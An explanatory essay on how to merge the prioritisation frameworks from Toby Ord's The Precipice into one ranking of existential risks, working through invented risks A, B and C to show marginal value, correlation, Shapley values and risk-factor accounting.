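# How to combine several prioritisation frameworks into one ranking of existential risks

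## The frameworks and the problem of joining them

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through an outcome that leaves people alive. In *The Precipice* (2020), a key text for people who work on these risks, the philosopher Toby Ord names two outcomes of the second kind: a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. An existential risk is a particular way such a catastrophe could happen, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war.

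By Ord's estimates, the risks differ enormously in size. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview from when his book came out, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He gave engineered pandemics one chance in 30, climate change one in 1,000 and natural pandemics one in 10,000. He presents these figures as best guesses, but if they are even roughly right, engineered pandemics are some three hundred times as dangerous as natural ones, which matters to anyone deciding how to spend a fixed sum on pandemics.

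People usually want the risks in a single order because money and people are limited. A foundation has a budget, and a researcher has one career. Those who refuse to compare the risks still end up choosing between them. A government that pays for asteroid telescopes and neglects disease surveillance has put asteroids first, whether or not anybody weighed the two against each other. An explicit order at least gives other people something specific to criticise. Ord defends his numbers on this ground. He says "I'd love to be pinned down", and remarks that some writers avoid figures because vague language is safer.

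### Five frameworks from one chapter

In Chapter 6 of *The Precipice*, "The Risk Landscape", Ord turns from describing the existential risks to comparing them. He uses five frameworks to consider where extra money or time would most reduce total risk, meaning the chance that at least one existential catastrophe happens in the period considered.

The best known framework is ITN, short for importance, tractability and neglectedness. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and its members use ITN to choose between causes of every kind. Importance is the value of solving a problem. For an existential risk, Ord usually takes this to be its contribution to total risk, meaning how far total risk would fall if that one risk disappeared. Tractability is the share of the risk that would be removed if the world doubled its spending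 on it, and neglectedness is how little the world already spends. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of what extra resources would achieve. To show how neglected a large risk can be, Wiblin and colleagues cite a fact from the book, that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's.

Another framework takes a single risk apart into stages. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how an extinction risk starts to cause damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it then reaches everyone. Each stage has its own layer of defence: prevention, response and resilience. A virus made in a laboratory would have to get out, then outrun quarantines and vaccines, then find the people on remote islands. Extinction follows only if all the layers fail, so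 its probability is the chance that the event starts, times the chance that it goes global once started, times the chance that it kills everyone once global. (The scheme suits extinction better than it suits dystopia, which need not kill anybody.)

Because humanity can lose its future only once, the probabilities of separate risks don't simply add up, and removing one risk gains nothing if another would have struck anyway. How often that happens depends on whether the risks are correlated. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs, which seems reasonable, since a world too divided to handle one danger will probably handle the next one badly too. He concludes that large risks matter even more, relative to small ones, than their probabilities suggest, and that correlation strengthens this effect.

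Ord also identifies risk factors and security factors, which can affect several of the listed risks at once. A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe through other risks, and a security factor, such as good international institutions, lowers it. The idea resembles one in public health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out such a war for a century would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk. A tenth of his total estimate of one in six is one in 60, or more than a percentage point, which is far more than he attributes to asteroids. The contributions of different factors overlap, however, so they need not sum to the total.

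The last framework, "soon, sudden, sharp", is a rule of thumb about urgency. A risk needs early attention if it is near, unfolds fast, and gives no smaller warning events first. Climate change is slow enough for voters and governments to see it coming and react, at least in principle, while a new disease may leave them only weeks. Nearness matters because people can postpone dealing with a later risk, but not one that is about to strike. Unlike the other frameworks, this one gives a reason to hurry rather than a probability or a sum of money.

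### The missing joins

In 2022, four people spent seven weeks writing a critique of this chapter for the Red Team Challenge, a programme in which small teams look for weak points in influential effective altruism ideas. They called Ord's mathematics of combined risks very solid, welcomed his attention to risk and security factors, and reported no major flaw in any of the frameworks he uses to judge how much a risk matters. But the chapter contains no procedure for combining five kinds of answer into one ranking, and as far as the team could tell, Ord had not used one to reach his own.

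The team also compiled *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list that is more specific about which links between the frameworks are missing. If one risk ranks higher on ITN but another is sooner, more sudden or sharper, how far should the second move up? How can anyone establish that one risk is sharper than another? ITN looks at risks one at a time, so where does correlation between them come in? And how should an ITN assessment use a finding about a single stage, for example that some disease would very probably spread worldwide but would hardly ever reach everyone?

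The critics illustrate the problem with an argument between two people. One puts AI first because it has the largest probability and is sharp, meaning that nobody can count on a smaller disaster to serve as a warning. The other puts nuclear war first because it scores higher on soonness and is a serious risk factor on top of whatever direct risk it carries, since even an exchange that fell well short of ending humanity could leave the survivors more exposed to other risks. The critics ask how the two could settle the matter without being arbitrary.

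Part of the disagreement is factual and depends on how well humanity would cope after a limited nuclear strike. Even a rough answer would turn the risk-factor half of the second person's case into percentage points, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this allows "an apples to apples comparison" between a risk factor and a risk. The other part is harder to resolve. Both people may agree that AI carries more risk and that nuclear war could come sooner, but still have no rate for trading years against percentage points, and better information about the risks doesn't supply one. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. That supports the second person on the size of the risk, but doesn't settle how much weight to give to how soon a risk could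 arrive.

Without an agreed rate, people can pick one that suits them, which worried the critics. They imagine lobbyists for the nuclear industry choosing weights that make nuclear weapons look less worrying. They have the same concern about everyone, including themselves, because they think nobody is free of bias. If a ranking is a weighted sum of scores and anyone may choose the weights, a person whose favourite cause leads on even one framework can put it at the top of the whole list by giving that framework enough weight, and the result will still look like analysis.

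Ord had already described a version of the same danger. In the interview, he called thinking in terms of risk factors "a dangerous observation" because many things society already values, such as better education, probably lower existential risk a little. People who cared about those things could continue their generic work and call it existential risk work, while neglected and more targeted work went undone. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether he meant motivated reasoning, and he agreed that it was that kind of thing. He still wanted to keep the concept because he feared that, without it, people who work on existential risk would be too insular and think in silos.

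The critics' complaint is probably only partly right. Ord equates a risk's importance with its contribution to total risk, which already allows for correlation if it is calculated properly. He measures risk factors in the same unit, and the stages also end in a probability that can go into the sum. Four of the five frameworks can therefore be combined, at least in outline, in a single calculation. The chapter never completes this calculation, and could not have done so without estimates of tractability, which it hardly attempts. The complaint is strongest against "soon, sudden, sharp", since Ord does not indicate how much extra priority a sooner or sharper risk should get.

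The critics acknowledged in a footnote that having several frameworks and no fixed weights might be an advantage, because the open question provokes discussion and further research that a finished formula would prevent. They said they were not fully convinced and had not thought about it for long, but on balance they expected more confusion than insight. They mentioned averaging over several models, a technique from machine learning, as a possible way to join the frameworks, but did not look into it. They ended by arguing for broad resilience, which depends less on comparing one risk with another.

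Their doubt should be taken seriously. The two people arguing over AI and nuclear war have to state their reasons, and a single score could easily have hidden that they disagreed only about how much it matters how soon a risk might arrive. But a budget has to be set even if the discussion continues for years. Allocating the money in effect means choosing weights, and it is better if other people can see them.

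### Three invented risks

A small example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty while avoiding arguments about real risks. The first column of figures gives the chance that each of three risks, A, B and C, causes an existential catastrophe this century. The tractability column gives the share of each risk that doubling the spending on it would remove. For A, this is 2% of its 10% risk, which would fall to 9.8%. A war factor, W, raises A and B.

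| Risk | Chance this century | Yearly spending | Tractability (share removed by doubling spending) | Order of arrival | Does W raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $500m | 2% | Third | Yes |
| B | 3% | $1,000m | 5% | First | Yes |
| C | 0.5% | $50m | 10% | Second | No |

The frameworks already disagree about which of the three should come first. Size favours A, neglectedness favours C, and soonness favours B.

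## Deciding what is being ranked, and for whom

Some of the disagreement over A, B and C goes away once people agree on the question. Anyone who asks how much safer the world would be without a given risk will put A first, B second and C third, because that is their order of size. But a donor with $1m a year to give usually wants to know how much that extra million would lower total risk if spent on a given risk, which is the marginal value of work on that risk.

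The table of invented risks contains enough for a rough answer. Doubling the spending on A would cost $500m a year and lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so the average million in that doubling buys 0.0004 points. The same calculation gives 0.00015 points for B and 0.001 for C. Now C comes first and B last. (The first extra million would do somewhat better than the average one, but if returns diminish in the same way for all three risks, the order stands.)

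Both orders are correct, but for different questions. The size of a risk matters to a government considering a programme large enough to end it altogether, or to a citizen wondering how worried to be. It is a mistake to work out one order and then spend money as if it were the other.

### Risks, factors and projects

The war factor W could also go on the list. If removing W would lower total risk by more than 3 points, it would rank above B by size, although its contribution overlaps with those of A and B.

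However, money can't buy "less of B" directly, only particular projects such as a laboratory, a stockpile or a team of inspectors. Suppose one such project costs $1m a year and would remove a thousandth of B. That is 0.003 points, three times what an average $1m achieves on C, so the best project on offer is in B, the risk that ranks last at the margin. *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* presents the extreme case of this problem. If a cause area is just a set of actions, somebody could define one that contains only the most valuable actions and call it the most important cause. That would be true but unhelpful, because the hard part is finding out which actions belong in the set.

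*Doing good badly*, a response to the philosopher Michael Plant's work on how to choose causes, gives a reason to keep comparing risks as well as projects. People use the broader comparison to decide which skills to learn, networks to build and careers to enter, as well as where to give, and for those decisions it helps to know an area's other strong options besides the best one. A student who trains for six years may find that someone else has finished the best project in the meantime. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours likewise argues, in *Why pick a cause?*, that a cause gives people planning their next steps a direction "neither too narrow nor too broad". A donor who is ready to give should therefore rank projects, while someone choosing a degree will probably do better to rank risks.

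### Whose money or time

When asked about the tractability of the main risks, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, said he had no clear ranking and didn't think it made sense to rank them that way, partly because tractability varies so much between people and between opportunities. For example, he thought the opportunities to work on nuclear risk were quite good for people able to train in both international security and global catastrophic risk, and perhaps more limited for others.

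*Against neglectedness*, a critique of how effective altruists choose causes, reaches a similar view. It argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. Since a person may have far more to offer one cause than another, it recommends studying pairs of a cause and a person. In the invented example, a person whose work on B achieves ten times as much as the average million spent there would lower total risk by 0.0015 points, and should rank B above C.

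A funder's ranking can also differ from a job seeker's. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection*, an interview with a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the interviewer describes a "funding-constrained" cause as one that is short of resources in general and money in particular, so excellent people who want to work on it can't get funding. Such a cause is very attractive to a donor. It is probably good for a job seeker too, but not the best, because another applicant adds less than another grant. The interviewer wasn't sure how much the particular shortage of money matters compared with the general shortage of resources.

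Whether the ranking is for one researcher or a whole field matters more. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers examining how their work affects existential risk, warns that people often forget that ITN is a tool for decisions at the margin. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it can guide an individual researcher but is unsuitable for entire research communities, influential intellectuals or grantmakers. If a whole community abandoned the crowded problems, those problems would become far more neglected. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), an earlier paper by Hendrycks and three colleagues, describes the other effect of such a shift, which is that neglected problems suddenly become overcrowded.

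How quickly this happens depends on how returns diminish. Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending on a risk adds the same benefit and halves the marginal value of further work. C starts with two and a half times the marginal value of A, so people who follow the list move money from A to C. The two marginal values become equal after only $60m has moved, when A has $440m left and C has $110m. If people keep following the list after that, every further million they move raises total risk, even though the list was correct when it was published.

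A single foundation can be big enough to have this problem on its own. If it gives $200m of new money to C, the first $75m does more good there than it would on A, and the remaining $125m does less. Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning seems right for a funder of that size, but a grantmaker with $1m is in much the same position as the individual researcher and can safely use the marginal order if not too many others are doing the same.

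### The period and the outcomes that count

Suppose that all of B's 3% risk falls within the next twenty years and none of A's 10% does. A then drops from first place to last on a twenty-year list, and work on it appears worthless, even though some of the work that would prevent A later may have to start now. A funder therefore has to choose the years in which it will spend separately from the years over which it counts the risk, since an organisation with a five-year budget can still care about the whole century.

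A ranking that counts only extinction may also differ from one that counts every existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika include enfeeblement and value lock-in among the hazards from advanced AI. In enfeeblement, people hand over so much to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. In value lock-in, a regime could, for example, use AI to enforce its narrow values through surveillance and censorship. Either could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

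If nine tenths of A were of this kind and B were purely an extinction risk, an extinction-only list would give A 1% and B 3%. At the margin, with the same spending and tractability, A would fall from 0.0004 points per million to 0.00004, well below B. The choice of list depends on how bad a permanent dystopia is compared with extinction, which better forecasts can't settle. Ord's definition counts both, so anyone who uses his estimates has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

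### Cutting a risk into pieces

Even with all of this fixed, somebody still has to decide where one risk ends and the next begins. *Everything is neglected*, an essay on charitable giving, asks what a donor should conclude if climate work as a whole has too much money but work on food systems within it has too little. It generally favours the more specific comparison, limited to the donor's actual options. This is sensible advice for most donors, but it doesn't tell them how specific to be.

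John Halstead, who worked on cause selection at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, proposed starting with the ratio of a problem's importance to the resources it already receives, and considering other influences on tractability afterwards. Plant replied that a problem that receives no resources would score infinitely well, and that the boundaries between problems are arbitrary. In his example, helping any poor person is as cost-effective as helping any other. Poverty as a whole receives a lot of money, but Plant can pick out a person, P, who receives no aid, and declare "helping P" a new cause. This cause scores infinitely well because nobody funds it, even though helping P is no better than helping anybody else.

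Halstead thought this went too far. He saw the infinite score as an edge case where a useful measure breaks down. He compared the measure to price elasticity, which describes how strongly demand responds to price and remains useful despite having the same defect. He accepted that there must be restrictions on what people compare, but thought that malaria and diabetes, for example, could be compared meaningfully.

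The invented example shows how much of the problem this answer removes. We can split A into ten parts, each with a 1% chance, and divide its $500m unequally among them. If each part keeps A's tractability of 2%, doubling the money on any funded part removes 0.02 percentage points.

| Item | Yearly spending | Average fall in total risk per extra $1m (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 of A | $0 | Infinite |
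| Part 2 of A | $1m | 0.02 |
| Part 3 of A | $4m | 0.005 |
| Part 4 of A | $10m | 0.002 |
| Part 5 of A | $15m | 0.0013 |
| **C** | $50m | 0.001 |
| Part 6 of A | $40m | 0.0005 |
| Part 7 of A | $50m | 0.0004 |
| Part 8 of A | $60m | 0.00033 |
| Part 9 of A | $120m | 0.00017 |
| **B** | $1,000m | 0.00015 |
| Part 10 of A | $200m | 0.0001 |

Only one score is infinite, as Halstead's answer would suggest. But half of A now ranks above C and another part ranks below B, although A ranked between them before it was divided. Excluding items with no funding would remove the first row but would not undo the other changes to the ranking.

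The new order is an improvement if the parts are separate dangers, each with its own remedies, because the single row for A gave an average, 0.0004, that hid some cheap opportunities. It is not an improvement if the parts are mere labels, like Plant's person P. For example, if the ten parts are ten countries where the same accident could begin, and work in any of them protects all ten equally, a million buys 0.0004 points whichever country it is spent in.

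The error in this second case is dividing the money while leaving tractability at 2%. Doubling the spending on Part 2 costs $1m and removes 0.0004 points of its 1%, so its true tractability is 0.04%. Doubling the spending on Part 10 costs $200m and removes 0.08 points, so its true tractability is 8%. With these corrections every funded part scores 0.0004, and A again ranks between C and B. Part 1 needs different treatment because, as *Against neglectedness* points out, a percentage increase from nothing is undefined. The estimator has to judge directly what the first $1m would achieve, which is again 0.0004.

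A ranking by size can't be fixed this way. Splitting A into ten parts of 1% each moves B into first place, even though the risks themselves haven't changed. Merging can have the opposite effect, and published lists do merge items. For example, 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict.

Baum's other main reason for refusing to rank AI, nuclear weapons, asteroids, extreme climate change and biological threats was that they are not really distinct. Nuclear power helps with climate change but can make the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Some people have proposed deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosives, which could also affect the risk from nuclear weapons. Astronomers have probably found most of the largest asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit Earth, so much of the remaining danger may lie in more unusual cases, such as a smaller asteroid that sets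 off a nuclear war by mistake. Anyone listing the risks separately must count that case under either asteroids or nuclear weapons, and whichever category includes it will look larger. Baum also saw tractability and neglectedness as closely related, since many of the easiest opportunities to reduce a risk have usually been taken once it gets a lot of attention.

These are good reasons to distrust a table that gives each risk one fixed tractability score for everybody. They are weaker objections to a ranking of projects for a specific funder, because the funder can count each project's effects on all the risks, both helpful and harmful.

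### A test for the list

People who rank more ordinary hazards have the same difficulty. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) point out in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking must group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that choosing the categories involves value judgements that can significantly affect the result. They advise considering several ways of grouping. They think it could also be useful to repeat the whole exercise with different categories, but that agencies are unlikely to have the money or patience, so other groups might have to do it.

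The order should not change when someone renames an item, splits it or merges it with another. With only a few existential risks on a list, one person with a spreadsheet can run a simple version of this test. Giving a second group of estimators the same item under a different description checks the effect of its name. Splitting the top item and estimating the chance, spending and tractability of each part afresh checks the effect of its boundaries. B and C must keep their places relative to each other, because nothing about them has changed; if they swap, the method suffers from rank reversal. A million spread over the parts in proportion to their present funding should also buy as many points as it did when spent on the whole. In the table above it buys only 0.00036 points instead of 0.0004 because Part 1 gets none of it, so the parts could not all have the same 2% as A.

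Merging B and C gives an item with a 3.5% chance and $1,050m of spending. Doubling that spending would remove 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.00019 points per million dollars. The combined item ranks below A, so the best opportunity on the original list is now part of the lowest-ranked item. This happens because B and C offer very different returns, and a list that joins them will mislead anyone who uses it to allocate money. The remedy is to keep them separate, and to keep dividing any other item until honest estimates give its parts about the same score.

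## Adding separate risks into one total

Adding the chances of separate risks gives a total that is too high, because it counts twice any century in which two of them would have struck. The error is slight when the chances are small, as when 10% for A, 3% for B and 0.5% for C are added to make 13.5%. It grows with the chances, and two risks of 60% each would add up to an impossible 120%.

It is easier to start from survival. Humanity gets through the century only if it escapes every risk. If the risks are independent, meaning that whether one would strike has no bearing on whether another would, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. Total risk is the remainder:

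total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of surviving A, B and C is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.995, or about 86.9%, so the total risk is 13.1%. We find how much one risk contributes by setting its chance to zero and repeating the calculation.

| Risk removed | Its own chance | Total risk without it | Contribution to total risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3.49% | 9.65 |
| B | 3% | 10.45% | 2.69 |
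| C | 0.5% | 12.70% | 0.44 |

Each risk's contribution is a little smaller than its own chance of occurring. The three contributions sum to 12.8 points, less than the total of 13.1, because none of them includes the centuries in which two risks would both have struck.

The same correction applies to small reductions in risk. It lowers the value of an extra million spent on C from 0.001 points to 0.00087, on A from 0.0004 to 0.00039, and on B from 0.00015 to 0.00013, but C still ranks first and B last.

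The correct total depends on what the original figures mean. B's 3% could be the chance that B would strike if no other catastrophe happened first, which is the meaning used in the formula. It could also be the chance that B is the catastrophe that actually happens. In that case, the outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the figures can be added directly to give 13.5%. Anyone who collects estimates from several experts should ask which meaning each expert intended.

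A single total also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defends this as a reasonable approximation because the difference between catastrophes such as extinction and permanent collapse is usually small compared with what either would destroy. It allows two exceptions. A "hellish" catastrophe, which creates astronomical suffering, would be much worse. And some risks are more likely in worlds with unusually high potential. For example, AI adds to the risk but could also bring humanity closer to realising its potential, and a measure of risk alone counts only the harm.

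### Why a large risk counts for more than its share

A is 3.33 times as likely as B, but removing A reduces total risk by 3.59 times as much as removing B. Ord sets out this result on pages 173 to 175 of *The Precipice* and in its Appendix D. Removing A helps only if humanity also escapes B, which has a 97% chance, while removing B helps only if humanity escapes A, which has a 90% chance. The larger risk is therefore discounted less. For independent risks, the ratio of the reductions equals the ratio of the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the ratio of the probabilities.

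The same holds for partial reductions. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three risks that humanity has a 20%, 10% and 10% chance of failing to avert. Eliminating one of the 10% risks raises the chance of averting all three to 72%, while cutting the 20% risk to 10% raises it to 72.9%. The post adds that halving a 20% risk is more realistic than eliminating a 10% one, which also favours working on the largest risk.

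At low levels of risk these corrections are small, but they grow quickly as the risks rise. Suppose A were 80% and B were 20%, for a total risk of 84%. Removing A would lower the total by 64 points and removing B by only 4, so A would matter sixteen times as much while being four times as likely. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% helps more than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). The paper also derives a rule for dividing a budget.

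Reducing one risk also raises the value of work on all the others. In the example with A at 80%, removing B saves 4 percentage points while A remains and 20 once A is gone. If the risks are independent, adding one to the list or removing one cannot cause a rank reversal among the others, since A's presence shrinks the contributions of B and C by the same proportion.

### How high the risks must be before this matters

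Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, discussed the result on the Effective Altruism Forum with commenter Vasco Grilo, who doubted that it mattered in practice. One of the paper's illustrations had three disasters with chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving them all. Grilo thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. In that case, people can add up the reductions in each risk and, if returns don't diminish, spend everything on the risk that a dollar reduces most.

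Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord had said so in Appendix D. Grilo replied that they need not be that close, and that 10% was low enough. If two risks r₁ and r₂ fall by small amounts d₁ and d₂, the chance of surviving both rises by

(1 − r₂)d₁ + (1 − r₁)d₂ + d₁d₂

When neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1 and the last term is a product of two small numbers, so the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂.

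Elga answered that if humanity has a chance s₁ of surviving one risk and a higher chance s₂ of surviving another, a small improvement to s₁ is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as the same improvement to s₂. If s₂ is 99%, improving s₁ is worth 10% more when s₁ is 90%, and about 24% more when s₁ is 80%. Elga concluded that the base chance of survival makes some difference, but a modest one when it is above 90%.

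For the invented risks, Grilo's shortcut is good enough. The correction favours A over C by about 11%, but an extra million buys two and a half times as many points on C. If the points per million stayed the same, A's probability would have to exceed 60% for the correction alone to put it ahead. Grilo's further claim, that real risks are "very much" within the 10% limit, is harder to accept as a general premise. Ord puts AI at that limit, and if somebody gave it a 50% chance, Elga's formula would give AI a 98% advantage, which could easily reorder a close list.

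### Risks that occur together, and risks that exclude each other

Assuming that risks are independent is convenient, but Ord doesn't think most pairs of them are. Without that assumption, we also need the chance that both risks would strike if neither pre-empted the other. Subtracting this overlap from the sum of their chances gives the total for the pair. Subtracting it from either risk's chance gives the amount by which removing that risk would lower the total. The table does this for A and B, leaving C out.

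| How A and B are related | Overlap | Total risk | Saved by removing A (points) | Saved by removing B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 13% | 10 | 3 |
| They are independent | 0.3% | 12.7% | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| They tend to occur together | 2% | 11% | 8 | 1 |
| B would strike only if A would too | 3% | 10% | 7 | 0 |

Two risks might exclude each other if one needed rapid technical progress and the other needed stagnation. Their probabilities then add up exactly, and each matters in proportion to its size. Two risks might instead tend to occur together if both were more likely in a divided world. In the third row of the table, A is still 3.33 times as likely as B, but removing A lowers the total risk by eight times as much as removing B. The overlap reduces the benefit of removing either risk by the same two percentage points, which is a small part of A and most of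 B. This is why Ord finds that correlation favours large risks even more.

Correlation can also change the order of the risks, which cannot happen if they are independent. Suppose the overlap between A and B were 2.8 points and C were independent of both. Removing B would reduce the total by only 0.2 points, because A would still strike in nearly all the same centuries, while removing C would reduce it by 0.45. C would then rank above B, although B is six times as likely. Without A, B would again rank well above C. This rank reversal is harmless because A's existence really does make work on B less useful, whereas splitting A on paper should never change the order of B and C.

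Estimates of how much the risks overlap are mostly guesswork. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* includes the questions of whether anyone can estimate the overlaps reliably and whether Ord is justified in expecting most pairs of risks to be positively correlated. It also describes a way to check a result without answering these questions, by calculating it with independent, fully correlated and fully anticorrelated risks and seeing what changes. Total risk can never be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of the risks. For A, B and C, it must lie between 10% and 13.5%, a narrow range because A is by far the largest risk. B's contribution is much less certain and can be anywhere from 0 to 3 percentage points.

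Ord's own figures allow a rough version of the same check. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table of estimates in the book, lists about one in 10 for unaligned AI, one in 30 for unforeseen risks from human activity, one in 50 for a group of other such risks that includes nanotechnology and dystopias, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Adding his one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for natural ones gives a plain sum of about 19%. The formula for independent risks gives 17.8%. Ord's stated total is one in six, or 16.7%, which is lower than both, as one would expect if the risks overlap somewhat more than they would by chance. But a gap of one point is weak evidence of this, because Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and he may have rounded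 the total.

### When two causes act together

The overlaps discussed so far involve two risks that would each have been enough to cause a catastrophe. Two causes can also combine to produce a single catastrophe, such as a pandemic from a pathogen designed with the help of AI. This could be listed under AI or pandemics, and people who estimate the two risks separately may well count it under both.

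Something like this seems to have happened on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In its "Ragnarök" series, forecasters estimate the probability that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to a particular cause. A global catastrophe need not be an existential one. At one point the probabilities for the different causes added up to about 150%. If the forecasts were otherwise sound, and no catastrophe had more than two causes, then half of the catastrophes forecasters had in mind must have had two. The likely pairs are AI with nuclear war and AI with biology. But the questions are separate, so the answers need not be consistent, and some of the extra 50 percentage points may be overestimation.

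Dividing every answer by 1.5 would bring the sum back to 100%, but it would cut the share for asteroids by a third, the same as for AI, even though asteroids hardly overlap with any other risk. Correcting the sum properly would require knowing which scenarios the forecasters were counting, and the site's numbers don't show that. Ord's table has a similar gap because, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out, he never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might include AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner, or AI that makes nuclear strategies unstable. A nuclear war caused by that instability could reasonably be counted under both AI and nuclear war.

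There are three common ways to share out such cases.

- **First cause.** All the credit goes to whichever cause comes first.
- **Removal.** Each cause gets its contribution to total risk, as in the calculations above.
- **Shapley value.** This is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. We remove the risks one at a time until none is left, note how far the total falls as each one goes, and average over every possible order.

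If A, B and C are independent, they can be removed in six orders. Removing A saves 9.65 points in the two orders where it goes first, 10 in the two where it goes last, 9.95 when only B has gone before it and 9.7 when only C has. The average, 9.83, is A's Shapley value. The values for B and C are 2.84 and 0.47, and the three add up to the total of 13.1%. The first-cause figures also add up to the total. If B's danger passes before C's begins, and C's before A's, they are 3 points for B, 0.49 for C and 9.65 for A. Both rules rank the risks in the same order, and someone ranking independent risks this small need not spend long choosing one.

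The choice matters more when causes overlap heavily. Suppose again that A and B share 2 points, so their total is 11%, and that B comes first.

| Rule | If either cause would have been enough | If both causes were needed |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | A 8, B 3 | A 8, B 3 |
| Removal | A 8, B 1 | A 10, B 3 |
| Shapley value | A 9, B 2 | A 9, B 2 |

Only the removal figures differ between the two columns. If either cause would have been enough, removing B alone prevents none of the shared 2 points. If both were needed, removing either A or B prevents all of them. A funder choosing where to work needs to know this difference. The first-cause rule would give B 3 points even where A alone would have been enough, so B would score higher merely for coming first. The Shapley value would give B 2 points in both cases, although removing B prevents 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second.

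The Shapley value is better suited to a pie chart, or any other account in which the shares have to add up to the whole. Even there, the results can depend on how people divide the list of causes. Suppose both causes were needed, and somebody replaces A with two necessary steps, A1 and A2. Three causes now divide the shared 2 points, and B's value drops from 2 to 1.67, although nothing about B has changed. Removing B would still save 3 points. Removal is therefore the safer basis for a ranking by the test of renaming and splitting.

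Its drawback is that the figures can't be added. A programme that eliminated both A and B would lower total risk by 11 points in either column of the table, but their separate contributions sum to 9 in one column and 13 in the other. Anyone considering such a programme has to calculate total risk with and without the whole programme.

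## Counting risk factors and layers of defence only once

Two risks that tend to strike in the same centuries usually share a cause. A war between great powers, for example, could make an engineered pandemic more likely and also push countries to rush out unsafe AI. Ord's risk factors are shared causes like this, and in the invented example the war factor W raises both A and B. Adding W to the list as a fourth item would count its harm twice, because all of that harm comes through A and B and is already included in their chances of 10% and 3%.

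### Measuring a factor in percentage points

In *The Precipice*, Ord treats a factor as something that can stand at a higher or lower level, and defines two quantities:

contribution = total risk now − total risk with the factor at its lowest achievable level

potential to make matters worse = total risk with the factor at its highest achievable level − total risk now

Both are measured in percentage points of total risk, as is the contribution of an ordinary risk. For small changes, Ord looks at the slope, which is how much total risk changes when the factor changes slightly from its current level.

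Suppose a war, W, has a one in three chance of breaking out this century. Without the war, A has a 9% chance and B 1.5%. With it, A has a 12% chance and B 6%. Weighted by the chance of war, these average to the 10% and 3% in the original table. Total risk is 10.8% without the war, 17.7% with it, and 13.1% when weighted by the chance of war. The possibility of war therefore adds 2.3 percentage points to total risk, and if war were certain it would add another 4.6. Each percentage point off the chance of war lowers total risk by about 0.07 points.

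The two quantities can differ greatly. If the same war had only a 1% chance of happening, its contribution would be 0.07 points but its potential would be 6.8. A list ranked by contribution would put such a war near the bottom, which suits someone looking for risk to remove but would mislead someone deciding which treaties can safely lapse.

Working through the two cases also accounts for the correlation that W creates between A and B. The total is 13.11%, compared with 13.14% from the formula for independent risks, so the correlation hardly matters in this example. It could matter for a factor with a stronger effect. An estimator who has modelled W this way should not subtract a further overlap for the correlation between A and B unless the two risks share another cause.

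A factor's contribution has to be causal. The critics' list, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, quotes Ord introducing his estimate for war by asking how much existential risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Taken literally, this question is about the effect of learning that there will be no war. Somebody who learned this about the next century would also conclude that the world was probably calmer and better governed than they had thought, and would lower their risk estimates for that reason too. Preventing a war in the world as it is would reduce existential risk by less. The calculation should use the total risk that would remain if someone prevented the war and changed nothing else.

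Security factors lower existential risk in the same way that risk factors raise it, and it is easy to list the same thing as both. Ord's examples of security factors include peace between great powers, which is the opposite of his main risk factor, great-power war. Strong and weak institutions are another such pair.

The definition in the EA Forum wiki entry *Existential risk factor* sets no minimum size and no limit on breadth, so almost anything can qualify. For example, one could define a factor called "humanity's failure to take existential risk seriously". It might account for most of total risk, since a world that took the subject seriously enough would presumably prevent most of the catastrophes. The factor would then rank above every risk on the list without helping a funder decide what to do.

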